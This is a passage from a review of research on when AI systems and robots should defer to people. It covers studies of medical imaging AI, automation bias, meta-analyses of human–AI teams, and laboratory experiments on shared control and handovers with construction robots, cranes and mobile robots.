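The later studies mostly test whether a better measure of uncertainty, or more options for handling a case, improves on these results. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands replayed 41,469 mammograms with an AI that estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI could settle 38% of exams alone. With radiologists reading the rest, the combination detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 under double reading, and led to 23.6 recalls per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The benefit was therefore less work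 rather than fewer errors. The AI would also have made about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist.

In a replay on liver scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining the two cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

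Results for ordinary learning to defer were less encouraging in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), which used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A system that chose between them also scored 92.0%, so deferral did not improve on the AI alone. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

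This large gain came from a small dataset. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled them into one composite reader, who does not correspond to any real radiologist. A version of the system that received only the name of the finding, with no information from the image, also scored 97.5%. The system had apparently learned which reader was best for each type of finding, not which images were difficult.

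A more basic problem for studies of language models is deciding what counts as a right answer. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compares a system's drug recommendations with the treating doctor's prescriptions, and uses a confidence score to identify visits for specialist review. Those prescriptions depended partly on which drugs were available and affordable, so the system may learn these constraints along with the doctor's medical judgement. Because the comparison always treats the doctor's choice as correct, it cannot show whether deferring to that doctor prevents errors.

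*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) uses synthetic patients and lets a model make a decision, ask for more information, or defer the case to a clinician. Because no clinically validated standard exists for when to defer, the study counts deferral as a non-decision, neither right nor wrong. It therefore cannot separate useful deferrals from unnecessary ones.

Language models' confidence scores are also harder to rely on. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests models' stated confidence on brain scans, cites a comparison of nine ways to estimate confidence on medical images. The methods differed most on high-confidence answers, which a deferral policy would let through without review.

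### Whether doctors read deferred cases the same way

Every replay that reuses old readings assumes that doctors would read a case the same way after an AI deferred it to them. Two experiments tested how people behave when they know an AI has deferred to them, and found changes in opposite directions.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder on pictures they expected to be difficult. Showing the AI's guess reduced accuracy overall. Accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right but fell by 8.7 points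 when it was wrong.

On this evidence, a replay could underestimate the benefit of deferral if the person does not see the AI's guess. Bondi and colleagues doubted that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, the researchers hid the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

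| Decisions where the AI's score was wrong or hidden | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician shown the AI's scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinician told that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's wrong scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed in advance that it did not mean this.

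An effect as large as the 11-percentage-point rise in missed treatments could cancel the gain in the German replay. Decision referral sent roughly a third of exams to radiologists, and cancer was about as common in those exams as in the rest. If those exams contained a third of the cancers, a drop of about eight percentage points in the radiologists' sensitivity on them would eliminate the 2.6-point overall gain.

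That number may not transfer directly. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians still saw the AI's scores for the patient's other possible diseases, which may have drawn attention away from the hidden one, whereas a mammography policy hands over the whole exam. Experience with such tools may also help, since missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used them before, compared with 13 among the others. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison.

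There is still little evidence on how experts respond when an AI system leaves a decision to them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that research on AI advice has generally assumed that the system advises on every decision. Replays of recorded cases cannot show how radiologists respond, but studies in working clinics can, such as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

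### Evidence on human–AI combinations in general

A broader objection is that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Combinations beat people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better performer by 0.23. Compared with the better performer, combinations gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

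However, few of these experiments involved deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision on every case. People who were worse than the AI at the task were probably also poor at judging when to overrule it. Under a deferral policy, they don't have to make that judgement. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss.

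*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later automated review by the same researchers, covers experiments with generative AI. Across 171 results, it found that people working with AI fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI did better, though this analysis was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work includes splitting a task into parts as well as sending whole cases to either the person or the AI.

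Both reviews support the check that Dvijotham and colleagues ran in Dhaka, because adding doctors may not help when the AI performs much better than they do.

### What the records leave out

A deferral policy removes the many easy exams that a radiologist would ordinarily read between difficult ones. In the Dutch replay, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score, so their exams would make up more of the radiologist's day. Reading many difficult images in a row could be more tiring, but the recorded readings would not show this effect because they come from days with a different mix of exams. A replay with fixed readings also cannot test a policy that tracks the radiologist's tiredness, such as the one by Mou and colleagues.

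The mix also affects the workload figures, which count readings rather than minutes. If an uncertain mammogram takes twice as long to read as a confident one, the Dutch policy saves about 24% of reading time instead of 38%.

Disease can also become more common among the deferred cases. Suppose 1,000 exams include eight cancers and the AI removes 600 normal exams. The cancer rate among the remaining 400 rises from 8 to 20 per 1,000, and a radiologist who sees cancer more often may become quicker to recall patients. The rate may not rise if the AI also decides the exams it confidently judges to be cancer, as the German and Dutch systems did, because this removes cancers from the radiologist's pile. In the Dutch study, the cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among deferred exams and 9.8 per 1,000 among those the AI decided.

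The results of a replay also depend on where the human readings come from. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI beat radiologists in studies that used specially arranged reading sessions. The two performed about equally in studies that used the original readings from routine screening. A replay based on arranged sessions could therefore underestimate the benefit of deferring to a doctor in practice.

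Thresholds can become less reliable with new scanners or populations. Leibig and colleagues' external test used two new sites, but both belonged to the same national programme, and the tests excluded the 12.3% of exams from less common makes of scanner. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested their British-American AI on another American population, its accuracy fell. CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists there, but only after it was trained on local cases with known outcomes. A hospital without such cases could not train it this way.

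Outcomes are hardest to establish for people whom doctors sent home. A biopsy normally follows a suspicious reading, so if the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, nobody may know whether she had cancer at the time. Leibig and colleagues counted an exam as normal only if later screening supported that result, which excluded women who had left the programme or reached their last appointment at 69. This is much less of a problem in the Dhaka data, because everyone included had a laboratory test for tuberculosis regardless of their X-ray result.

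In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) planned to study 22,621 mammograms from a ten-year screening programme but could analyse only 5,136 because of problems retrieving the data. Their error rates apply to the whole programme only if the missing mammograms were similar to those analysed.

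## Laboratory experiments with construction robots

Experiments with construction robots put a person at the controls, so unlike replays of medical records, they can measure how much that person helps when the robot performs poorly. But most of these experiments fix the division of work before a trial starts, so they show how well each arrangement performs and don't show whether a robot can detect when to switch between them.

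The most complete results come from the façade robot that Chen and colleagues tested at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The robot drills holes in a concrete plate, places a bracket against it and fastens the bracket with screws.

### Three modes and one blend of commands

Chen and colleagues ran each job in three modes. In teleoperation, a person in a virtual-reality headset moved both arms with hand controllers and performed every step, from finding the target to stopping the tool. In automatic mode, an experimenter started the robot and nobody corrected it afterwards. The robot followed pre-programmed waypoints and fixed rules and could not replan if the scene changed.

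Shared mode divided each job into stages. For drilling, the operator chose the target and brought the drill near the wall, the robot did the fine alignment and drilling, and the operator then withdrew the drill.

The controller blends the operator's and the robot's commands according to the human share, α. If α is 0.5 and the operator commands the arm to move right at 4 centimetres a second while the robot commands it to move left at 2, the arm moves right at 1 centimetre a second. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) used this constant equal weighting to help a remotely driven robot avoid obstacles.

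Averaging works badly when two sensible commands conflict. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the robot steers right, the averaged command steers toward the pillar. Switching avoids this because only one party has control at a time. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which the weight jumps between 0 and 1. The façade robot's shared mode is fairly close to switching, since either the operator or the robot dominates each stage.

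Gradual changes in the weight can also frustrate operators. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), the robot's share of control grew as it approached its goal. Operators felt in control but frustrated, probably because the robot resisted their late corrections. This arrangement suits takeovers poorly, because someone who steps in when a robot is about to miss its target needs the most control near the end.

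When commands conflict, Chen and colleagues rank them in this order:

1. The emergency stop or a safety interlock halts all motion.
2. Limits on force and workspace override the operator in protected stages, such as contact with the wall.
3. The operator's command replaces the robot's while the operator holds the grip button.
4. The robot's controller runs the task if nothing above it applies.

Every command, including the operator's, passes through a safety filter, which can reduce it, reject it, stop the arm or back the tool out. An operator who panics and pushes too hard therefore cannot exceed the force limit. The drawback is that the operator cannot override the limit even if a faulty sensor has triggered it.

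Releasing the grip button ends the override and restores the blend. This makes handing back control very easy, perhaps too easy if a startled operator drops the controller.

### Results in normal conditions

Each of the ten novice operators completed ten recorded trials of every task in teleoperation and ten in shared mode, starting with a randomly assigned mode. This gave 100 trials per task in each of these modes. The automatic mode also ran 100 times per task, with the same fixture and calibration. Trials longer than 300 seconds counted as failures.

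| Task | Teleoperation | Shared | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling: success | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Drilling: average time | 92.5 s | 38.7 s | 15.0 s |
| Placing a bracket: success | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Placing a bracket: average time | 198.6 s | 74.3 s | 41.2 s |
| Fastening a screw: success | 3% | 68% | 93% |
| Fastening a screw: average time | 231.4 s | 109.6 s | 58.4 s |

The times cover only successful trials, so the teleoperation times for brackets and screws come from four trials and three trials.

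Adding a novice made the robot worse at every task when conditions were good. Teleoperation scores were very low specifically because the robot had to swing an arm round to the other side of the concrete plate to reach the bracket and screws, and operators could rarely manually control this movement. In shared mode, the robot did it for them.

The benefit of a handover therefore depends heavily on which parts of the task the robot hands over. If the automatic mode passed its three failed brackets in every 100 to a person using full teleoperation, and these were no harder than the others, a 4% success rate would add about one success for every 830 brackets the robot attempted. If the robot kept control of the arm movement and asked for help only with the stages that operators handled in shared mode, the 81% success rate would add more than two successes for every 100 brackets.

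A separate drilling test gave the operators more of the work one stage at a time.

| Stages under the operator's control | Success | Tilt of the hole | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.8° | 15.0 s |
| Choosing the target | 92% | 2.5° | 18.3 s |
| The above and the approach | 88% | 3.0° | 21.7 s |
| The above and fine alignment | 72% | 12.2° | 32.4 s |
| The above and drilling | 58% | 14.5° | 58.5 s |
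| All five, including retraction | 53% | 15.0° | 92.5 s |

The largest drop came when the operator took over fine alignment. In the main experiment's shared mode, the operator also controlled three of the five stages, but handled retraction instead of alignment. Success in that mode was 82%, with a tilt of only 2.2°. The main experiment also gave operators more freedom to recover from mistakes, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a novice seems much more useful for choosing where to drill than for holding the drill straight.

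Success was defined generously, as a hole counted if the drill penetrated the wall without jamming, triggering a safety stop or running out of time. The intended depth was 50 millimetres, but the successful teleoperated holes averaged 31. On average, the automatic holes were 15 millimetres from their marks, those drilled under shared control 23 and the teleoperated ones 36. Even 15 millimetres would probably be too far for a bracket with fixed screw holes.

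Operators reported a lower workload under shared control than under teleoperation. After the drilling task, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The average score fell from 61.7 out of 100 under teleoperation to 32.9 under shared control, and frustration fell from 60 to 30. Chen and colleagues did not measure workload for the other two tasks or fatigue over a long shift. The scores also don't cover the work of monitoring an automatic robot for failures.

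No unintended collisions occurred in any recorded trial. Two shared drilling trials exceeded a force limit, after which the robot backed out and the operator recovered the job. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which mode finishes more work, but very little about which is safer. Chen and colleagues say their observations are not a formal safety certification.

### Poor light, blocked views and moving objects

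The case for human help is stronger when the robot cannot see properly. Chen and colleagues repeated the drilling task under eight kinds of disturbance, running another 100 shared and 100 automatic trials for each.

| Condition | Shared: success | Automatic: success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| 25% of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
| 50% of the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| 75% of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |
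| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% |
| Falling objects | 82% | 93% |
| Robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% |
| Other moving objects | 74% | 42% |

Automatic control was better when the disturbance was mild or brief, such as a falling object, but shared control was much better when something kept blocking the view. The difference in dim light was small enough to be due to chance. The 100 shared trials also came from only ten people, so they are weaker evidence than trials by 100 different people would be.

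With three-quarters of the view blocked, the holes that the robot successfully drilled automatically tilted by 11.2° on average, compared with 3.4° for shared control. However, the automatic holes were closer to their marks, missing by 18.0 millimetres compared with 25.5 millimetres for shared control. The blockage may have degraded the robot's estimate of the wall's angle more than its estimate of the target's position.

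Shared control may have performed better partly because it allowed retries, and not only because of human judgement. Operators could reinterpret the scene, correct the arm and restart a failed stage, while the automatic mode could not try again. An automatic robot that moved its camera and retried might reduce the difference without human help. The researchers also didn't repeat teleoperation under the disturbances, so the results don't show how a person with full control would have coped.

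### What a switch between modes could gain

Since each mode is better in different conditions, a robot that changed mode at the right moment should beat both. Suppose 20% of holes have 75% of the view blocked and the rest are normal. The expected success rates are:

- always automatic: 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 33% = 83.4%
- always shared: 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 73% = 80.2%
- a perfect switch: 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 73% = 91.4%

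A perfect switch would turn eight failures in every 100 holes into successes, and it would need an operator for only 20 of the holes. Without a switch, automatic control is the better choice unless blocked views are common. If *b* is the share of blocked holes, shared control wins when

82 − 9*b* > 96 − 63*b*

which is true when *b* is above about 26%. If only half the view is blocked, the threshold rises to 40%.

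Chen and colleagues did not test such a switch. Their operators chose the mode for each stage in advance, and the experimenters knew which disturbance they had set up. The 91.4% is an estimate based on their separate results, and it assumes that a robot would always recognise a blocked view and never raise a false alarm.

A real detector would do neither. Let *d* be the share of blocked holes it catches and *f* the share of normal holes it hands over unnecessarily. The success rate, in per cent, is then

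83.4 + 8*d* − 11.2*f*

A detector that catches 80% of blocked holes and hands over 10% of normal ones would yield 88.7%. One that catches half of the blocked holes but hands over 40% of normal ones would yield 82.9%, slightly worse than never switching. Each missed deferral loses 40 percentage points and each unnecessary one loses 14, but normal holes are four times as common, so false alarms add up.

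The robot already rejects a target if the camera's confidence is too low, and that rejection could trigger a handover to a human expert. The published results do not separate the targets it rejected from the holes it started and drilled badly. The handover would be easy to build if most of the 67 failures with a 75% blockage were rejections, but it would need a different trigger if the robot mostly accepted the targets and then drilled badly.

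Real handovers might also succeed less than 73% of the time. The operators in the shared trials had their headsets on and had controlled the arm from the start, while someone called away from another job would first have to work out what the robot was doing. But these operators were novices, and a skilled one might do better.

### An arm that hands control back and forth

In *KUKAloha*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a more clearly defined exchange of control with an industrial robot arm at the University of Michigan. The operator moves a tabletop model about one-seventh the size of the arm, and the full-sized arm copies the movement of each joint. When the arm's camera can see a printed marker on the object, the software disconnects the operator and records the arm's position. The robot then aligns itself, grips the object and returns to the recorded position before the operator regains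 control.

That return is a useful safeguard. If the robot handed back control from wherever it had gripped the object, the model and the full-sized arm would be in different positions, and the arm might move suddenly when they reconnected.

The test task was to steer past obstacles, line up with an object and lift it.

| Method | Success | Time | Collision rate | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
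| Virtual reality | 35% | 89.6 s | 55% | 33 cm |
| Teach pendant | 85% | 258.7 s | 0% | 4 cm |
| Tabletop model alone | 60% | 77.6 s | 10% | 26 cm |
| Tabletop model with automatic gripping | 80% | 43.6 s | 5% | 2 cm |

A teach pendant is a handheld control panel that an operator uses to move a robot in small steps. It was by far the slowest method, but it had the most successes and no collisions. Xu and colleagues call the version with automatic gripping the best overall, which is reasonable if speed matters most. The pendant may be better where a collision could injure someone.

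The paper does not state how many people took part. Every success and collision rate is a multiple of 5%, which would be consistent with 20 trials per method. If so, the shared system and the pendant differed by one success and one collision. The abstract claims a lower workload, but the results contain no measurement of it.

Virtual reality was the worst way of controlling the Michigan arm, and it was the only kind of teleoperation that Chen and colleagues tested in the façade experiment. Their 53% for drilling may therefore be due as much to the headset and controllers as to the people using them. A slower, more precise device such as the pendant could be a better fallback when there is time to use it.

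### Cranes, excavators and control by touch

Machines that need continuous correction are harder to hand over one stage at a time. A tower crane's load swings whenever the crane speeds up or slows down. In *Haptics-based force balance controller for tower crane payload sway controls*, Zhu, Zhou and Du (2022) compared ways of stopping the swing in a virtual-reality simulation with 34 people aged 19 to 30.

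Participants guided a load through a zigzag corridor adapted from a practical exam for crane operators. They did this twice under each of four conditions, in shuffled order. They steered the crane with a joystick every time, and only the method of controlling the swing changed:

- With no aid, they judged the swing by eye.
- With push buttons, they braked by driving the crane against the swing.
- With the haptic controller, a device that conveys forces through touch, they held a pole that tipped as the load swung, and they steadied the load by balancing the pole.
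- With automatic control, software pushed the load back towards its proper position, using its current displacement, its accumulated past displacement and how fast the displacement was changing.

The haptic and automatic methods were faster and more accurate than the other two. The two did not differ significantly in completion time or in how closely the load followed the route, but people using the haptic controller knocked over significantly fewer poles (*p* = 0.001) and placed the load more accurately at the end (*p* = 0.015). They also reported less workload and more trust.

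Zhu and colleagues suggest that automatic correction interferes with an operator's sense of how the load responds to the controls. If so, help from an automatic system could leave the operator less ready to take over. The experiment did not test this directly, because the automatic system never failed, so nobody had to take over. The software also had an unrealistic advantage because it pushed directly on the load, as if through extra motors, instead of acting through the crane. The human operators still had fewer collisions, although a more advanced controller might have changed the result.

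Excavator studies suggest that assistance affects operators differently. *Blended Shared Control of a Hydraulic Excavator* (2017) describes a one-twelfth-scale excavator whose software predicted the next point the operator needed to reach and continuously blended its own commands with theirs. Digging efficiency rose for every operator, but the effect on cycle time depended on the operator's skill and style. Testing only average performance could therefore miss operators whom the assistance slows down. A small model also leaves out many conditions that matter for commercial autonomous earth-moving machines, such as unstable ground and people nearby.

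Touch could also make the takeover easier. Robohub's *Seamless transitions between autonomous robot capabilities and human intervention in construction robotics* (2022) presents a Stanford University design for robots that weld steel and seal the joints between concrete slabs. The robot normally works alone. If it fails or encounters something new, the operator takes over with a haptic device and feels the contact between the tool and the material. A welder can see the tool's position on camera but can't easily judge from the image how hard it is pressing.

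The system also records the operator's movements and forces so that the robot can learn to handle similar problems by itself. The hope is that one person could eventually supervise many robots. This would save labour, but the operator would know less about each robot when it needed help, and two robots might need help at once.

### How rarely the research reaches a building site

*Enabling human-robot collaboration in unstructured construction environment through sharing control* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies of physical robots under remote shared control and divides the systems into two classes. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, the task cannot continue without human input. The operator may give movement commands that the software blends with its own, movement commands guided by the robot, or general instructions that the robot turns into movements. In "human-on-the-loop"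 systems, the robot works alone until the person or the robot starts a handover.

Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of trigger for robot-initiated handovers. Some systems estimate how likely the robot is to fail, and others estimate how much a person's help would improve the result. The difference matters because the optimal deferral rule compares the machine's expected error with the person's. A robot that estimates only its own risk of failure would hand a difficult bracket to a novice teleoperator, even though the novice would almost certainly drop it or run out of time.

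Robot arms made up 48.4% of the robots in the review and excavators 5.7%, so there is little evidence on some of the heaviest machines on a site. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that communication delays cut the efficiency of remotely operated hydraulic excavators to between 40% and 60% of that with an operator on board. The façade robot had a delay of only 45 milliseconds between headset and arm, so its results might not hold over a slower connection.

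*Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026) is a broader review that sorts 214 articles by how far robots and people can improvise together. The scale runs from manual work at level 0, through robots that adapt their grip or learn from demonstrations, to joint creative problem-solving at level 6. Most of the research is at the lower levels, where people still have to deal with the unexpected. This supports having someone available to take over, but it is not evidence that the takeover will succeed.

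Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have not explored real-world deployment enough, particularly trust, training and adaptability. They do not count how many studies took place on building sites. *Cognitive Workload in Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction* (Antwi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings of 32 related experiments on mental workload. Only one used an active building site, while 21 used virtual reality and ten used controlled physical settings.

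Neither review reports how many studies recruited experienced construction workers, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Antwi and colleagues found that the 32 experiments also largely left out multitasking, cramped spaces and coordination with several other workers or machines. On a working site, an operator would often be dealing with all of these when a robot requested help.

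## Laboratory experiments on when people take over

An operator who decides when to take over may be too busy with other work to notice that a robot needs help. The robot could instead monitor its own progress and change who is in control, but it might then interrupt someone who was doing well. Researchers have compared these arrangements in the laboratory, mostly with small or simulated robots, and their results are mixed.

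### When either side can switch

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested a wheeled robot with two modes. The operator could either drive it with a joypad or click a location on a map for the robot to drive to by itself. Under human-initiative control, only the operator could switch modes. Under mixed-initiative control, the software could too, and each could reverse the other's switch.

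An earlier version of the paper, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), gives the switching rule in full. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected is in the way. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, *e*, and keeps a running average:

*E*ₙ = 0.06*e*ₙ + 0.94*E*ₙ₋₁

Each new reading makes up only 6% of the average, so a brief pause hardly changes it. Limits on acceleration cap the error at 0.1 metres a second. If the robot had been moving perfectly and then stopped, the average would pass the original threshold of 0.07 metres a second after 20 readings.

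Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying earlier trials and picking those that best matched when people had switched modes. The rule therefore reproduced operators' habits, good or bad. In a pilot test, it switched so often that it got in the operators' way. The researchers then replaced the sharp threshold with fuzzy logic, which sorts errors into overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large". The final rule changes the mode when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, because a driver who reverses is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

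When this rule detects slow progress, it gives control to the other side. It does not estimate whether that side would do better, a comparison the optimal deferral rule requires.

Sixteen people used the system in a simulated arena. In one area, artificial noise in the laser sensor made the self-driving mode unreliable. In another, the operator had to compare drawings of rotated objects while the robot was moving. The researchers also tested a version in which only the software could switch modes.

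In a second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot around offices at the University of Birmingham. They looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented casualties (meerkats for the living and teddy bears for the dead), then marked them on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had a weak wireless signal.

| Who could switch modes | Average time | Workload out of 100 | Switches per trial |
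|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation: software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation: both | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| Real robot: nobody, joypad only | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none |
| Real robot: operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot: both | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

Mixed-initiative control was the fastest in the simulation, but the same people had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of its advantage over operator-only control. The comparison with software-only switching is fairer because the order of those two conditions varied. In that comparison, mixed-initiative control was 18 seconds faster, but the operator's workload was slightly higher.

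With the real robot, operators who could switch modes were significantly faster than those who had only the joypad. When the software could switch modes too, the average time was 22 seconds longer than when only the operator could, but this difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to see it better, or struggled to get past the box. The software's goal was still the centre of the room, so it registered these movements as poor progress and switched the robot to self-driving mode. The operator switched back, and a few seconds later the software could take over again. Operators made about 11.7 switches per trial in this condition, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch, and some of the extra switches probably reversed ones the software had made.

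Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more often with people who were already slow.

Both experiments were small, and neither found a significant difference in collisions, which were rare in every mode. The results therefore give some evidence about speed and workload but almost none about safety. The researchers suggest that the software should predict where the operator wants to go, explain why it is switching, or negotiate with the operator before switching. Negotiation would still need a time limit, because an operator who has lost contact with the robot can't reply.

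### Which measure of confidence should trigger a request

A robot that asks for help before it gets stuck has to estimate how reliable its next action is. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four ways of making this estimate. Their simulated robot dog had to find a tennis ball in a small maze and avoid a trap. It learned by trial and error, estimating how much reward each action would bring. The researchers stopped the training early in each of 200 mazes, so that about 8% of its learned actions were wrong.

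The measures were:

- how often the robot had visited its current position in training
- the gap between the estimated values of its best and second-best actions
- the same gap, adjusted for how much those estimates had varied
- how far the current estimate was from the upper end of its own recent values

Each measure flagged the 15% of situations in which it rated the robot least confident. The last measure worked best, flagging 82.7% of the wrong actions and not flagging 90.9% of the right ones. The simple gap between the two best actions flagged 67.3% of the wrong actions, and the adjusted gap flagged 28.9%. Counting visits was the worst overall, because the robot had passed through the area around its starting point so often that this measure always rated it confident there.

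Even with the best measure, more than half of the robot's requests for help would be unnecessary. In 1,000 situations, about 82 of the robot's actions would be wrong. It would ask for help with 68 of those and miss 14, but it would also ask for help with about 84 actions that were right.

Crockett and colleagues also report an F1 score of 94.4%, which combines the share of confident actions that were right with the share of right actions that the robot kept. A robot that never asked for help would score higher, at about 96%, because most of its actions were right. The share of errors caught and the number of unnecessary requests are much better guides to whether a trigger is worth using.

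All four measures also leave out the person's chance of doing better. That omission mattered little in a maze that a person could see from above, but it would matter for jobs like the façade robot's bracket placement.

### Asking for help compared with waiting for someone to notice

Crockett and colleagues then tested the best trigger with seven people, who played a memory game on one screen while the robot searched for tennis balls on another. In one two-minute round, the robot beeped when its confidence was low and waited for a command. In the other round, the person had to notice a problem and press a key to take control.

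The robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it asked for help and 19.3 when the person had to notice problems. People also made slightly more matches in the memory game when the robot asked, though this difference could easily be chance. All seven participants said that watching for problems took more mental effort.

This is weak evidence because only seven people took part. The statistics are also doubtful, because comparing seven people with themselves gives six degrees of freedom and the paper reports 13. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because a beep removes much of the need to choose between checking the robot and concentrating on the memory game. Participants who often checked the robot did worse at the game, and those who concentrated on the game left the robot stuck for longer.

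Takeovers were also easy in the maze because the robot stood still until the person answered, and the person could see the whole problem at a glance on the screen. A person asked to take over a moving machine would have less time and would need to understand more.

### Novices and experienced operators

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the robot never asked people to take over, so they had to decide for themselves when to do it. Each of the four scenarios had a planned failure point, and the researchers timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds.

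The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover, though one later thought that the robot in one scenario might have recovered if given a little longer.

The researchers then continued each simulation from the operator's waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. Interventions by novices did not significantly improve exploration over leaving the robot alone (*p* = 0.13). Interventions by intermediate and experienced operators improved it significantly when the researchers pooled the four scenarios. In the third scenario, however, the robot explored more without human help than with it.

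Novices and intermediate operators often pointed the robot in a poor direction. In the first scenario, they sent it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty. Experienced operators were better at steering it away from the place where it had failed. Novices also stepped in early, but that may not have been a mistake, since early help should save time if a robot is about to get stuck. The experiment can't separate the effect of when operators stepped in from the effect of where they sent the robot.

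Allowing only one intervention per mission also penalized early action, because a novice who used the only waypoint on a small problem could do nothing about a bigger one later. On a real mission, the operator could correct a bad waypoint a few seconds after placing it, so the experiment may underestimate how useful novices would be.

The five experienced operators are too few to represent rescue specialists in general, and the statistics probably overstate the certainty of the differences. The analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as independent, although someone who is quick to intervene in one mission is likely to be quick in the next. The overall comparison of ground covered was only just significant (*p* = 0.036), which fits poorly with the much stronger differences reported between individual groups.

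Intermediate operators had the least confidence in their interventions, at 4.2 out of ten, yet they outperformed the more confident novices. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots should estimate expertise from how people behave, then give novices clear prompts and interrupt experienced operators less. They did not test this, and a robot would need to observe several interventions before it could estimate a person's expertise.

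### Losing track of the machine

Operators get constant feedback while driving a robot, because they see whether each command has the expected effect. When they are only watching, they can look away for a minute without missing anything, which tempts them to look away for longer. If an alarm then sounds, they must rebuild their situation awareness, which psychologists divide into perception (where the robot is), comprehension (why it is in trouble) and projection (what it will do next).

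Results from the simulated arena hint that people readily stop watching the robot. When the software could switch modes, operators finished the object-comparison task about as quickly as they did with no robot to look after. When they had to switch modes themselves, they took about six seconds longer. Practice may explain part of this difference, but one participant told Chiou and colleagues that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". Being able to neglect the robot helps while it is working well, but it leaves the operator badly prepared to take over.

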